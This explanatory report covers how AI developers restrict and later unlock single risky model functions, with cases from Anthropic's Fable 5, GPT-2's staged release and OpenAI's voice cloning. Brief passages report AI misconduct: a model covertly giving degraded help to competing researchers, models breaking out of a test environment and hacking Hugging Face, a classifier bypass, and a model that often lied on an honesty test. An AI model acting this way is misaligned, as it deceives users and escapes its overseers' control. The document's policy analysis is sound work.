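# Withholding and gradually unlocking single high-risk functions of released AI models

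## What does it mean to hold back one function of a released model?

Suppose a company builds a speech model that can copy any voice from a short recording, and sells it with only a few fixed voices. Customers can make those voices read any text, but the company doesn't let them upload a recording of a neighbour or a politician to copy that person's voice.

AI developers restrict many functions of their models. A function is one thing a model can do, such as copying a voice, drawing a real person's face or clicking through a website, considered apart from the rest of the model. A restriction is any rule or technical measure that keeps some or all users from a function the model can perform. Unlocking means lifting or loosening a restriction later, for everyone or for a wider group. Many of the best-known cases come from OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, including Voice Engine, a voice-copying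 model that it still offers only to selected customers.

A developer worried about one function of a model can delay the whole model, but then everyone waits, including people who want it for something harmless. The developer can instead release the model with that function blocked. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, faced this choice in June 2026 with Claude Fable 5, because it thought the model's skill in biology could help someone build a weapon. It released the model and blocked almost all biology questions. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), waiting for better safeguards would have delayed the model for all users by weeks or months. Under the partial release, requests from biologists and from people with everyday health questions went to a weaker model.

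### Five ways to restrict a function

The simplest restriction is to leave the function out of the product. Users reach the model through a website or an API (an interface through which other software sends requests), and neither offers a command for the function. Google's image-analysis service works roughly like this. Its facial recognition covers only a particular set of celebrities, and Google limits who may use even that (Shevlane 2022, *Structured Access*).

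A developer can also train the model further on harmful requests paired with refusals until it declines similar requests. *Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a guide to restricting models already in use, notes that such training steers a model away from dangerous outputs but does not directly remove the capability.

Classifiers are separate models that inspect requests, outputs or both, and block those they flag as breaking the rules. Anthropic runs them on every request to Fable 5. When one flags a biology question, the system sends it to Claude Opus 5, which is less capable in biology.

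Under trusted access, only users whose identity or purpose the developer has checked, or whom it has invited, can use the function. For example, Mythos 5 is built on the same underlying model as Fable 5 but has fewer safeguards. Anthropic released it only to a small number of partners for defending computer systems, according to the company's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

A developer can use paying tier, or subscription level, to decide which functions users get and how much they can use them. In July 2026 Anthropic limited use of the whole Fable 5 model this way. For the first week, subscribers on several paid plans could use up to half of their weekly allowance on it, and after that they needed usage credits.

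Developers combine these methods. O'Brien and colleagues give the example of a laboratory that lets outside auditors, but not other users, retrain a model. All five methods work best while the model stays on the developer's own servers, because anyone who downloads the weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, can train the refusals away and run the model without a classifier.

### What a developer can undo overnight

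A developer can add a missing command, approve more customers or open a function to a cheaper plan overnight, because none of these steps alters the model. It can move a classifier's threshold, the score above which the classifier blocks a request, just as quickly. Undoing trained refusals takes more training, and so does teaching a classifier to distinguish two kinds of request that it confuses. The speed of a change is a poor guide to how much testing came before it, since a developer may study a question for a year and then make the change overnight.

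On June 12, 2026, the US government put export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which required the company to cut off foreign nationals. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Fable 5 returned on July 1, after the government had lifted the controls and Anthropic had trained a classifier against the bypass that prompted them. Anthropic later spent several weeks loosening its biology safeguards, which involved rewriting the classifier's rules, consulting experts, producing new training data and retraining the classifier. A developer can therefore restrict access by identity quickly only if it has already built a way to check identity.

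Researchers are working on a reversible restriction that would remove the skill itself. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) note in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* that refusals and classifiers leave the capability in place, while training a separate model for each group of users, with the sensitive texts filtered out, is too expensive. Their method adds small modules to the layers of a network, one for each sensitive field. During training, the shared core and the virology module both process virology papers, but the core learns from them only some of the time, while the module always does. The knowledge therefore collects in the module, which an operator can later switch off for some users and leave on for others.

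In one test on children's stories sorted by topic, the researchers measured how much ordinary training would have produced the same performance, as a fraction of the full amount. The model scored 0.99 on a topic with its module on and 0.61 with it off. A model that had never seen stories on that topic scored 0.65, so the performance left after switching off a module was about what general knowledge of stories provides. The method also worked on models trained on virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics texts. However, the largest model had 5 billion parameters, against 405 billion for Meta's Llama 3.1, and the attempts to recover the removed skills used only a small amount of data.

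### The classifier trade-off

Classifiers let some harmful requests through and block some harmless ones, an error called a false refusal. In a hypothetical set of 1,000,000 requests, 1,000 (0.1%) are harmful. A strict setting catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly refuses 2% of the harmless ones, while a looser setting catches 90% and wrongly refuses 1%.

| Invented example | Strict setting | Looser setting |
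|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests that pass | 50 | 100 |
| Harmless requests refused | 19,980 | 9,990 |
| Harmful share of all blocked requests | 4.5% | 8.3% |

Harmful requests are so rare in this example that even the strict setting, which looks accurate, blocks about 21 harmless requests for every harmful one it blocks. The looser setting lets through 9,990 more harmless requests and 50 more harmful ones, a ratio of about 200 to one. Whether that change is worthwhile depends on what the 50 can do. Most people would probably accept it for spam, but they might not for instructions on growing a pathogen. The looser setting halves false refusals and doubles the number of harmful requests that get through, so a developer could truthfully report the first effect and a critic the second.

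Many unlockings only move the boundary in this way, keeping the same model and classifier. If retraining instead produced a classifier that caught 95% of harmful requests and wrongly refused only 1% of harmless ones, the developer could loosen the restriction without letting through any more harm. The August update to Fable 5's biology safeguards seems to have involved both kinds of change. Anthropic says that the boundary moved to allow more harmless requests and that the classifier became better at fine distinctions, and reports that about 85% fewer biology requests are diverted to the weaker model. It says the new classifier would still generally trigger on harmful requests, but doesn't give the rate at which they slip through. An outsider therefore can't tell how much of the loosening came from the better classifier.

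At launch, Anthropic deliberately set its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. The margin catches more of the requests whose harm is hard to see, and a user who slips past the classifier may still reach only harmless requests. The cybersecurity classifier that Anthropic trained in June blocked the reported bypass in over 99% of cases, but it also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

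Measured results follow the same pattern. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) tested different ways of filtering prompts with a checker called Jev. One configuration change cut refusals of harmless prompts by 6.8 percentage points but raised the share of harmful prompts answered by 3.2 points. On the invented traffic above, the same change would mean about 68,000 fewer harmless requests refused and 32 more harmful ones answered, so the two effects differ far more in number of requests than in percentage points. Adding a second check, on the model's answers, lowered the share of harmful prompts answered from 6.5% to 5.6% but caused new false refusals, especially of harmless questions about fiction or sport that used violent words.

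Models that refuse more harmless prompts are not reliably safer, though. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), an audit of 21 language models, found that they refused between 0.26% and 40.70% of harmless prompts, with almost no correlation between a model's rate and how often it complied with harmful ones. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) offers an explanation. During refusal training, models learn to react to harmless phrases that happen to appear in the harmful examples, and then refuse ordinary questions containing them. Both studies concern the models' own refusals, so their results may not apply to separate classifiers. Still, some false refusals evidently protect nobody, and a developer can remove them without reducing safety.

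### Why developers restrict

Developers most often cite misuse as their reason for restricting a function, as Anthropic did with biology. The law can also require restrictions. The export controls of June 2026 left Anthropic no choice, and *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) notes that sexual content may be acceptable in one culture and subject to legal limits in another. A developer can also restrict a function for fear of lawsuits, before any court or regulator has acted.

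Reputational pressure can affect developers faster than law. O'Brien and colleagues note that Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of toxic output, and that Meta withdrew Galactica, a model prone to making things up, after three days. They expect such withdrawals to become harder as customers build products on a model, because those customers may move to a competitor if it is withdrawn. Legal and reputational worries can therefore encourage a developer to restrict a function before launch but discourage it from doing so afterwards.

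Computing power is scarce and expensive, and a developer may limit a function that uses a lot of it to a few users for that reason alone. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) estimates that running the largest Llama 3.1 model on one's own machines requires at least $200,000 worth of processors, even at reduced precision. Developers who host their models pay such costs themselves. The weekly cap on Fable 5 would make equal sense as a way to spread limited capacity or to sell credits.

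The remaining motive is revenue, which often accompanies a sincere concern for safety. OpenAI released GPT-3, a large language model, only through an API partly for commercial reasons, Shevlane writes, and partly out of concern that people could mass-produce disinformation with a freely copied model. Solaiman and colleagues observe that high prices can deter malicious users but also shut out people who cannot pay.

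One restriction on Fable 5 shows how hard it can be to separate safety motives from commercial ones. At launch the model quietly gave worse help, or none, to people trying to build competing AI models. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* reports that the company had not disclosed this in the model's documentation. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic defended the measure as a way to avoid speeding up the actors most willing to break its terms. That is a safety argument, but the restriction also protects Anthropic from competitors. After researchers complained, the company apologised for "the wrong tradeoff" and made the restriction visible to users, but kept it in place.

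### From GPT-2 to structured access

The debate about holding back AI models largely goes back to GPT-2, OpenAI's language model, announced in February 2019. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), written mostly by people who worked at OpenAI, explains that the company had trained four sizes and feared that people would use the larger ones for fake news, impersonation by email and automated abuse on social media. OpenAI published the smallest, with 124 million parameters, immediately. The versions with 355 million, 774 million and 1.5 billion parameters followed in May, August and November.

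OpenAI used the nine months to collect evidence. Four partner institutions studied how readily people believe generated disinformation, how extremists might use the model, what biases it had and how well software could detect its text. The company also monitored online forums and found some talk of misuse, mostly from people with little technical skill, but no clear sign that anyone was acting on it at scale. It acknowledged that it could not see what well-resourced groups such as state agencies were doing. Meanwhile, students at two universities had rebuilt the model independently, and one group had published its version. The 2019 report therefore justifies release on two separate grounds, that little misuse had been observed and that determined outsiders could reproduce the model anyway. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*,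 recalls that many academics had thought the danger overblown from the start and that some suspected a publicity stunt.

GPT-2's staged release held back whole models. Shevlane, then at the University of Oxford, considers model size a crude way to limit misuse, since the smaller versions were worse at writing fake news because they were worse at most things. A developer also cannot recall a model that people have downloaded. He therefore proposed structured access, under which people can use a model without receiving the information they would need to rebuild or alter it. The developer limits what they can do with the model through use controls, which are built into the software or the procedure for getting access. It also needs controls on modification and reproduction, because users could otherwise remove the use controls. With GPT-3, OpenAI treated extracting keywords as generally safe,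 prohibited spam, and judged uses such as writing social media posts case by case. It could watch for violations, block users and later withdraw a function that proved harmful.

Shevlane raises the objection that structured access concentrates power in companies with a commercial interest in selling the service. He answers that governments or independent bodies could set the rules, and that publishing a model gives each person the freedom to use it but no say over how others use it. This answer depends on how strong the outside rules are, but OpenAI itself wrote the rules for GPT-3.

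Irene Solaiman, the lead author of the 2019 report, later ranked release options on a gradient with six levels: fully closed, staged release, hosted access through a website, access through an API, downloadable, and fully open. At the levels in between, a developer can also gate access by admitting only selected groups. Gating is unreliable once users can download the model. The weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion leaked 12 days after its first hosted release. The gradient ranks whole systems, so a hosted model with voice copying switched off is on the same level as one with every function switched on.

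Recent work looks more closely at what users can do with a released model. Solaiman and colleagues distinguish a model's availability from its accessibility, which depends on cost, ease of use and how well the model suits a given need. A simple chat window widens access for people without technical training, including those who mean harm. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) applies the idea to single subjects. Its proposed system would refuse borderline requests by default and open each category of sensitive knowledge only to users verified for it, on the reasoning that a request alone rarely reveals who is asking or why. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) makes a similar case for giving cyber defenders special access, with classifiers that let approved researchers through. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) would add registration, identity checks and monitoring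 as capability rises. Monitoring presumably stays part of the scheme because verifying who users are doesn't show what they will do with the answers.

### Iterative deployment

OpenAI calls its practice of releasing systems in steps and learning from their use "iterative deployment". *Our approach to AI safety*, an early statement of the idea, gives as one reason that society needs time to adjust to more capable systems. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, from 2025, presents advanced AI as one point in a continuous series of systems, so that the best way to prepare for the next system is to learn from the current one. OpenAI adds that it may limit riskier models to trusted users or constrained settings. It also describes its caution over GPT-2 as belonging to an older view, in which advanced AI would arrive in one sudden jump.

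Miles Brundage, a co-author of the 2019 report and later OpenAI's head of policy research, disputed this history. He wrote on X that the GPT-2 release was "100% consistent" with iterative deployment, because the company had released the model in increments and shared lessons at each step. He worried more about the burden of proof. As he read it, the new account treats concerns as alarmist until someone produces overwhelming evidence of imminent danger, and lets the company keep shipping in the meantime. He took part in the decisions he was defending, but the 2019 report supports his claims about the incremental release and the published findings.

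Staged release and iterative deployment can look alike from outside, since both can start with a small release and move to a larger one. In a staged release, the developer evaluates each stage before opening the next. Iterative deployment, as OpenAI describes it, also includes testing before launch but relies heavily on what happens afterward, so some evidence about a function arrives only once people are using it. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when a developer releases often and changes little each time, but doubted that OpenAI's successive systems would differ so little. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, objected that gradual rollouts may expose the public to harmful capabilities before the developer has fully dealt with them.

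OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model trained for long-running tasks failed during limited internal use in ways that the company's existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, added monitoring of the model's whole sequence of actions, and then restored limited access. It concluded that the episode reinforced the value of iterative deployment. Because the failures appeared in internal use, however, the case is better evidence for small, closely watched steps than for learning from public use.

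## How could an outsider tell whether a restriction was lifted on evidence or because of competition?

When OpenAI paused its long-running model and later restored limited access, it published an account of what it had changed in between. Developers lift many restrictions with much less explanation. An outsider may see only the date, an announcement and perhaps a system card, the developer's report on a model's risks, tests and safeguards at release. Outsiders then have to compare what they can see with what they would expect if the developer had acted on evidence, and with what they would expect if it had reacted to a rival.

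### Signs of evidence

In a hypothetical example, a developer stops its image generator from editing photographs of real people. It announces that it will lift the block once its classifier catches 95% of attempts to make sexual images of them. Six months later, it publishes a test in which the classifier catches 96%, and it unlocks the function, along with a new tool for people to report pictures of themselves.

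The developer named the 95% target in advance, so it couldn't choose one after seeing the score. The published test lets outsiders compare the score with the target. The reporting tool improves protection, so the developer isn't simply accepting more risk than before.

Real conditions for lifting a restriction are rarely exact. Many developers publish safety frameworks, which describe how they will test and control their strongest models. According to a safeguards update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), these frameworks often leave risk thresholds implicit. Outsiders have to infer the thresholds from what the company does, such as restricting access or delaying a launch. Google's framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), allows external release of a model with certain dangerous capabilities only after "the appropriate governance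 function" finds the safety case adequate. A safety case is a documented argument that a system is safe enough. An outsider can't check this condition, because Google's own staff decide what counts as adequate.

Under its Preparedness Framework, an internal system for rating risks, OpenAI promises not to release a model it rates "high" risk without first adding safeguards (Fortune, February 2026). This promise is easier to check in one respect, since outsiders can often see whether safeguards exist, but they need test results to know how well those safeguards work.

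Most frameworks focus on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and autonomous behaviour, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). For a function such as copying a voice or drawing a face, there may be no written condition to meet before the restriction is lifted.

A developer may have lifted a restriction because of private tests, so a lack of public evidence doesn't prove that competition was the reason. It may also have restricted the function as a precaution and later learned that the danger was smaller than it feared. For example, OpenAI had no definitive evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released in February 2026, reached its "High" level for cybersecurity, but it applied the stricter safeguards because it couldn't rule this out. If later tests had shown that the model fell short of that level, OpenAI could have loosened the restriction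 on good evidence without adding any new protection.

### Signs of competition

Competition is a more likely explanation when a rival released a similar product shortly before, when the developer or its staff mention rivals as a reason, or when the developer offers no new data with the unlocking. A company looks better if it credits an unlocking to safety work, so an admission that rivals mattered is stronger evidence than a claim that safeguards improved.

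Staff sometimes admit that competition influenced a decision. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if it couldn't make its models safe enough. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher's article for the watchdog group the Midas Project, collects explanations from people at the company. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME that the company couldn't make commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said that the old rules had created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked dangerous capabilities. He doesn't believe that Anthropic made unreasonable judgements as a result. His remark still makes it harder for outsiders to separate evidence from competition, because competition can affect the safety testing as well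 as the decision based on it. A developer under that pressure might meet its own condition for lifting a restriction by testing less thoroughly.

When a developer keeps or tightens a restriction while rivals offer the same function, as OpenAI has with voice copying, that is evidence that competition isn't driving its decisions. The evidence is weaker if few customers would pay for the function, because the developer gives up little by withholding it.

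### Why timing alone is weak

A rival release shortly before an unlocking may be a coincidence, though such releases are easy to find and people often treat them as decisive evidence of competitive pressure. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose rivals release comparable products at random, 12 times a year on average. If the developer's decision has nothing to do with them, the chance that at least one release falls in the 30 days before an unlocking is 1 − e^(−12 × 30/365), or about 63%. At 4 releases a year, it is about 28%.

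Suppose also that 90% of unlockings driven by competition come within 30 days after a rival's release, and that the outsider initially considers competition and evidence equally likely. If an unlocking does follow a release within 30 days, Bayes' rule gives a probability of 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.63), or about 59%, that competition drove it. With 4 rival releases a year, the probability is 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.28), or about 76%.

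| Rival releases per year (invented) | Chance of one in any 30 days | Probability of competition if one came just before | Probability of competition if none did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 63% | 59% | 21% |
| 4 | 28% | 76% | 12% |

In a crowded market, a month with a rival release raises the estimated likelihood of a competitive motive by only 9 points, while a month without one lowers it by 29.

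An outsider can check whether a rival released a comparable tool shortly before the restriction was lifted, but the result depends on which tools count as comparable. If every new image tool counts as a rival to an image generator, there will be a release shortly before almost any date. A shorter window reduces coincidences but misses companies that need a few weeks to respond. With 12 comparable releases a year, the chance of at least one in any given week is about 21%. If half of competition-driven unlockings came within a week of a rival's release, finding a release in the week before an unlocking would raise the probability that competition drove it from 50% to about 71%.

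Several cases are better evidence than one. If a developer unlocked five functions, each within 30 days of a rival's release, the probability that competition was the motive would rise from 59% to about 86% in the crowded market. This assumes that all five unlocks had the same motive and that their dates were unrelated. If rivals' releases come in clusters, the true figure is lower.

The return of Anthropic's Fable 5 on July 1, 2026 shows how timing can mislead. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) describes the excitement, about ten days earlier, over GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model that matched Claude Opus 4.8 at multi-step tasks. A 30-day rule would count this as a sign of competition. But the government had lifted its export controls on Fable 5 the day before its return, which is enough to explain the date. GLM-5.2 could still have influenced the officials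 who were debating the release, in which case competition between countries, rather than companies, would have played a part.

### Other causes

Factors other than politics can produce the same pattern as competition. User demand is the hardest to separate from competition, because customers who see a function elsewhere start asking for it. But people also want functions that no rival offers, and a developer may be responding to them. A new law or court ruling can determine when a function opens or closes.

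The supply of computing power can also affect when a company lifts a restriction. Fortune (2026) reported in August that OpenAI said stricter security for testing and training its models had needed "substantial engineering work" and a meaningful amount of computing power, and had delayed research. A company might withhold a function because the safeguard takes too much computing power to run, then unlock it when more processors arrive, without learning anything new about the danger.

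The passage of time also makes the two explanations harder to separate, because safeguards and rival products both generally improve from year to year. A function unlocked after two years will therefore usually follow both better safeguards and stronger competition, whatever the developer's reasons.

Comparing functions and developers can help. If a developer opens one function and keeps another closed while rivals offer both, competition can't easily explain the difference, and risk, cost or demand are more plausible explanations. If several developers with very different safeguards open the same function within weeks of each other, competition becomes a better explanation than a shared discovery about safety. A rival's product can also be a safety argument for lifting a restriction, since it lowers the marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what people can already do elsewhere.

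Evidence and competition can both shape the same release. Suppose the developer in the photograph example plans to open its editing function in June, but moves the launch to March when a rival launches one that month. Its tests show that the classifier still misses too many pictures of teenagers, so it keeps photographs of minors blocked. Competition explains the date and evidence explains the block, so it helps to ask separately why a function opened when it did and why it opened in the form it did.

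### Do developers keep their commitments?

A condition stated in advance is useful only if developers stick to it. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most systematic check so far. The researchers scored 16 companies on eight commitments made to the US government in 2023 and 2024, on matters such as testing, security and public reporting. They split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, and a company earned a point only if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what it promised. Two researchers scored every indicator independently and agreed on 75.6% of the scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

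The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, and Apple, which signed last, scored 13%. These figures measure published proof more than conduct. A company that kept a promise without publishing proof scored zero on it, although most of the commitments didn't require publication. On protecting model weights, 11 of the 16 companies scored zero, and some may have withheld details for security reasons. The scoring was more generous elsewhere. Companies that didn't generate audio or images still earned points for labelling them, and the researchers gave credit for a good step even where the company's other behaviour contradicted it.

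Two other reviews examined whether companies had kept their promises from the May 2024 AI Seoul Summit to set thresholds for intolerable risk and publish how they would respond. The Midas Project (2025) judged that most of the 16 signatories it reviewed had not fully kept the promise. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of 20 signatories had not published a framework.

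The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) graded nine companies on 37 indicators. Seven experts read public material and company survey answers and gave grades in six areas, which the institute averaged. Anthropic came first with a C+. The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause, in some cases by making them depend on what competitors do. They also called stated commitments an unreliable guide to practice at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. The grades rest on judgement, and four of the companies didn't answer the survey, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. The finding about weakened pledges is firmer, because anyone can compare the old and new documents.

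Gallagher reports that xAI's framework of August 2025 ruled out deploying any model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later xAI released a coding model that scored 71.9%, and argued that the limit didn't apply to a model made for coding. This is an unusually clear case of a condition failing, because xAI had set a numerical limit in advance and the published score exceeded it.

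The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex is less clear. OpenAI's framework called for special safeguards against a model deceiving people or sabotaging research once the model reached "High" for cybersecurity. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), OpenAI said these were needed only if the model could also work alone for long periods. It called its wording "ambiguous" and acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure such autonomy and relied on substitute tests. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, said the wording didn't look ambiguous to him. Without an outside body to settle the meaning, the developer decides whether it has met its own condition.

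The Midas Project looks for broken promises, so its list can't show how common they are. These checks also all cover whole companies or whole models, and none measures how often developers met a stated condition before unlocking a single function.

### Selective disclosure

Developers also choose which measurements to publish. In the White House study, all 16 companies reported what their models can do, and Wang and colleagues attribute this to market forces. Even OpenAI earned no point for reporting its models' limitations.

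Publishing only the best test results can greatly distort the evidence. Suppose, as another invented example, that a classifier isn't good enough but has a 10% chance of passing each test by luck. One test would mislead outsiders 10% of the time, but a developer that ran ten independent tests and published only the best would have a passing score about 65% of the time. Researchers call this the file-drawer problem because the failed results stay in the drawer. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes that developers state whether they ran unreported tests on earlier versions of a model, whether the tested version is the one they released, and when each audience received the results. With those answers, an outsider could tell whether a developer had the test result before it made the decision.

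Developers often publish no safety results. The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* reports that SemiAnalysis, a research firm, checked 857 models from nine Chinese companies and found published, model-specific safety results for only 31. Only nine had them at or before launch. The firm gave no comparable figure for American companies, several of which publish system cards for major models. But system cards can be selective. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) warns of "safetywashing", in which a company publishes measurements that look reassuring but have little to do with real safety. Its suggested remedies include outside audits and independent testing.

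The law may require developers to disclose more. California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. OpenAI's framework, published in May, promised to assign each new model a risk tier in four categories, including loss of control. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that the Midas Project found no tiers for the next three major releases. OpenAI said it was confident that it complied, and it had published results under its separate Preparedness Framework. Those results may be sound, but they don't show which tiers the models belong in.

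Investigators can also demand documents that a company would never publish. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) announced such a demand in October, as part of an inquiry into cybersecurity incidents. These included a July attack in which OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. The state sued in November. Attorney General Rob Bonta blamed the attack on a culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Because the state's claim is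 about motive, internal emails and meeting notes could support or undermine it in ways that system cards can't. But the case concerns how OpenAI tested its models, and a court need not release everything the state collects.

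## Why is OpenAI's voice cloning still limited to selected customers?

In March 2024 OpenAI named two safeguards that it thought any wide release of voice cloning should have. Its internal discussions aren't public, but outsiders can compare those safeguards with the terms on which customers may copy a voice today. They can also compare OpenAI with ElevenLabs and other firms that sold voice cloning to the public while OpenAI held it back.

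### How Voice Engine copies a voice

OpenAI built Voice Engine, a text-to-speech model, in late 2022 and described it in June 2024 in *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research*. The model trained on recordings paired with transcripts. It learned to predict the most probable sounds a speaker would make when reading a given text, allowing for differences in voice, accent and speaking style.

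To copy a new voice, the model needs a 15-second recording, a transcript of it and the new text to read. It uses a diffusion process, which starts from random noise and removes some at each step until the audio closely matches how the recorded person would read the new text.

Voice Engine can copy a voice from a clip about as long as a voicemail greeting, without further training on the speaker. A separate training run for each voice would take time, during which OpenAI could carry out checks. Generating speech in a newly copied voice also probably takes little more computing power than using a preset voice, which OpenAI has chosen and recorded with a consenting actor. A shortage of computing power is therefore an unlikely reason for the restriction.

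### Preset voices and private partners

OpenAI first tested Voice Engine internally, on a mix of public and private voice samples, and from the summer of 2023 demonstrated it to senior policymakers. In May 2023 it had begun choosing professional actors, with help from talent agencies and casting directors. OpenAI added their voices to ChatGPT's voice mode in September 2023. It says it launched the model only for voice mode because the technology brought new risks.

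In November 2023, OpenAI opened an API with six preset voices, which developers could use to read blog posts aloud, for example. For each voice, an actor had recorded a 15-second sample. This surprised Willison (2024), a programmer who had built a tool on the API.

The preset voices are therefore clones too, so OpenAI was already selling speech in cloned voices by the end of 2023. The only thing missing was a way for customers to supply their own recordings.

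In late 2023, OpenAI gave a few private partners access to voice cloning. Its *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (2024), which publicly previewed the model on 29 March 2024, describes how they used it. Age of Learning, an education company, produced voice-overs and spoke to pupils in real time. HeyGen, which makes video avatars, translated people's speech into other languages in their own voices, so that a French speaker's English kept a French accent. Dimagi used the model to give community health workers feedback in languages such as Swahili, and other partners worked with people who couldn't speak or had lost their voices.

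The partners had to agree not to impersonate a person or organisation without consent or legal right. They needed explicit, informed consent from the original speaker and had to tell listeners that the voices were AI-generated. They also could not build tools that let individual users create their own voices, so they couldn't resell cloning to the public. OpenAI watermarked the audio to trace its origin and monitored how the partners used the model.

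### The pilot that OpenAI cut back

OpenAI had prepared to sell voice cloning more widely. According to BGR's *ChatGPT delayed a feature that people shouldn’t be allowed to use anyway* (2025), citing TechCrunch, the company planned to add the function to its API on 7 March 2024 under the name Custom Voices. It would have given access to 100 developers whose apps had a "social benefit" or used the technology in "innovative and responsible" ways, and it had already set prices. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI applied for a trademark on the name Voice Engine just over a week before the preview.

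When OpenAI previewed its voice cloning tool, about ten developers had access and nobody else could sign up. A spokesperson said OpenAI had scaled back the release after feedback from policymakers, industry experts, educators and creative workers (The Japan Times, 2024). OpenAI didn't publish the feedback, so outsiders can't tell which objections persuaded it.

When OpenAI published the preview, authorities were investigating automated calls that had used an AI-generated imitation of President Joe Biden's voice. Thousands of voters had received the calls just before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024. OpenAI wrote in the preview that the risks were "especially top of mind in an election year". The calls did not use Voice Engine, and Biometric Update's *‘Hi mom, it’s me’* reports that the affair implicated ElevenLabs, although the article wrongly dates the calls to November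 2023.

In the same post, OpenAI named two safeguards for any broad deployment of synthetic voices. The first is a check that the original speaker is knowingly adding their voice to the service. The second is a "no-go voice list" that detects and blocks new voices too similar to those of prominent figures.

These conditions are specific enough that an outsider can look for both tools. But OpenAI didn't say how often the check must catch an impostor, or define "too similar" or "prominent". It also didn't promise in the 2024 post to release the function once both tools existed. It wrote that it might never deploy the technology widely, and that it would decide after further conversations and the results of its small tests.

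OpenAI also urged changes it couldn't make alone, such as banks no longer using voice recognition to protect accounts. It didn't say whether it would wait for those changes before releasing the tool.

### From ten partners to "eligible customers"

A year later, little had changed. In March 2025, OpenAI wrote in *Introducing our next generation audio models* that it was exploring ways for developers to bring their own voices, in line with its safety standards. In May, BGR reported that only a short list of partners could use Voice Engine. OpenAI told TechCrunch that it was learning from uses including speech therapy, language learning, customer support, video game characters and AI avatars.

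OpenAI loosened the restriction in December 2025, when *Updates for developers building with voice* (Salama, 2025) announced "broader access" to Custom Voices. OpenAI recommends them to organisations that want a distinctive brand voice or customer support agent, but says that to ensure safe use it still limits them to eligible customers, who should contact their account director or the sales team. The new models also reproduce the original voice sample more closely. OpenAI reported that its latest text-to-speech model made roughly 35% fewer word errors on standard tests, but it gave no comparable figures for safeguards against unauthorised copying.

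In *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (September 2026), OpenAI still tells developers to ask its sales team about eligibility for voice cloning and how to request access. Its current documentation doesn't explain what makes a customer eligible.

An approved customer must now upload two recordings. In the first, the speaker reads a fixed phrase, available in 16 languages, stating that they own the voice and consent to OpenAI making a synthetic copy. The request fails if they depart from the script. The second is the sample that the model copies, which may last up to 60 seconds, twice the limit in an earlier version of OpenAI's *Text to speech* guide. OpenAI rejects the request if the two recordings come from different people. Customers can reuse a speaker's consent recording for several attempts to copy the same voice, and an organisation can create at most 20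 voices this way.

On 16 October 2026, OpenAI opened a related function, prompt-to-voice, to every API customer, according to its *Changelog* (2026). It creates a voice from a written description, such as a calm adult voice with an American accent and a steady pace. The customer uploads no recording, so there is no speaker whose consent OpenAI could check.

| | Voice from a recording | Voice from a description |
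|---|---|---|
| Who can create one | Eligible customers | All API customers |
| What the customer supplies | Consent recording and a sample of up to 60 seconds | A description in words |
| Maximum per organisation | 20 | 100 |
| Where it works | GPT-Live, OpenAI's model for spoken conversation, and three other interfaces | GPT-Live only |
| Protection against imitation | Speaker in the sample must match the consent recording | Ban on requests to imitate named people or fictional characters |

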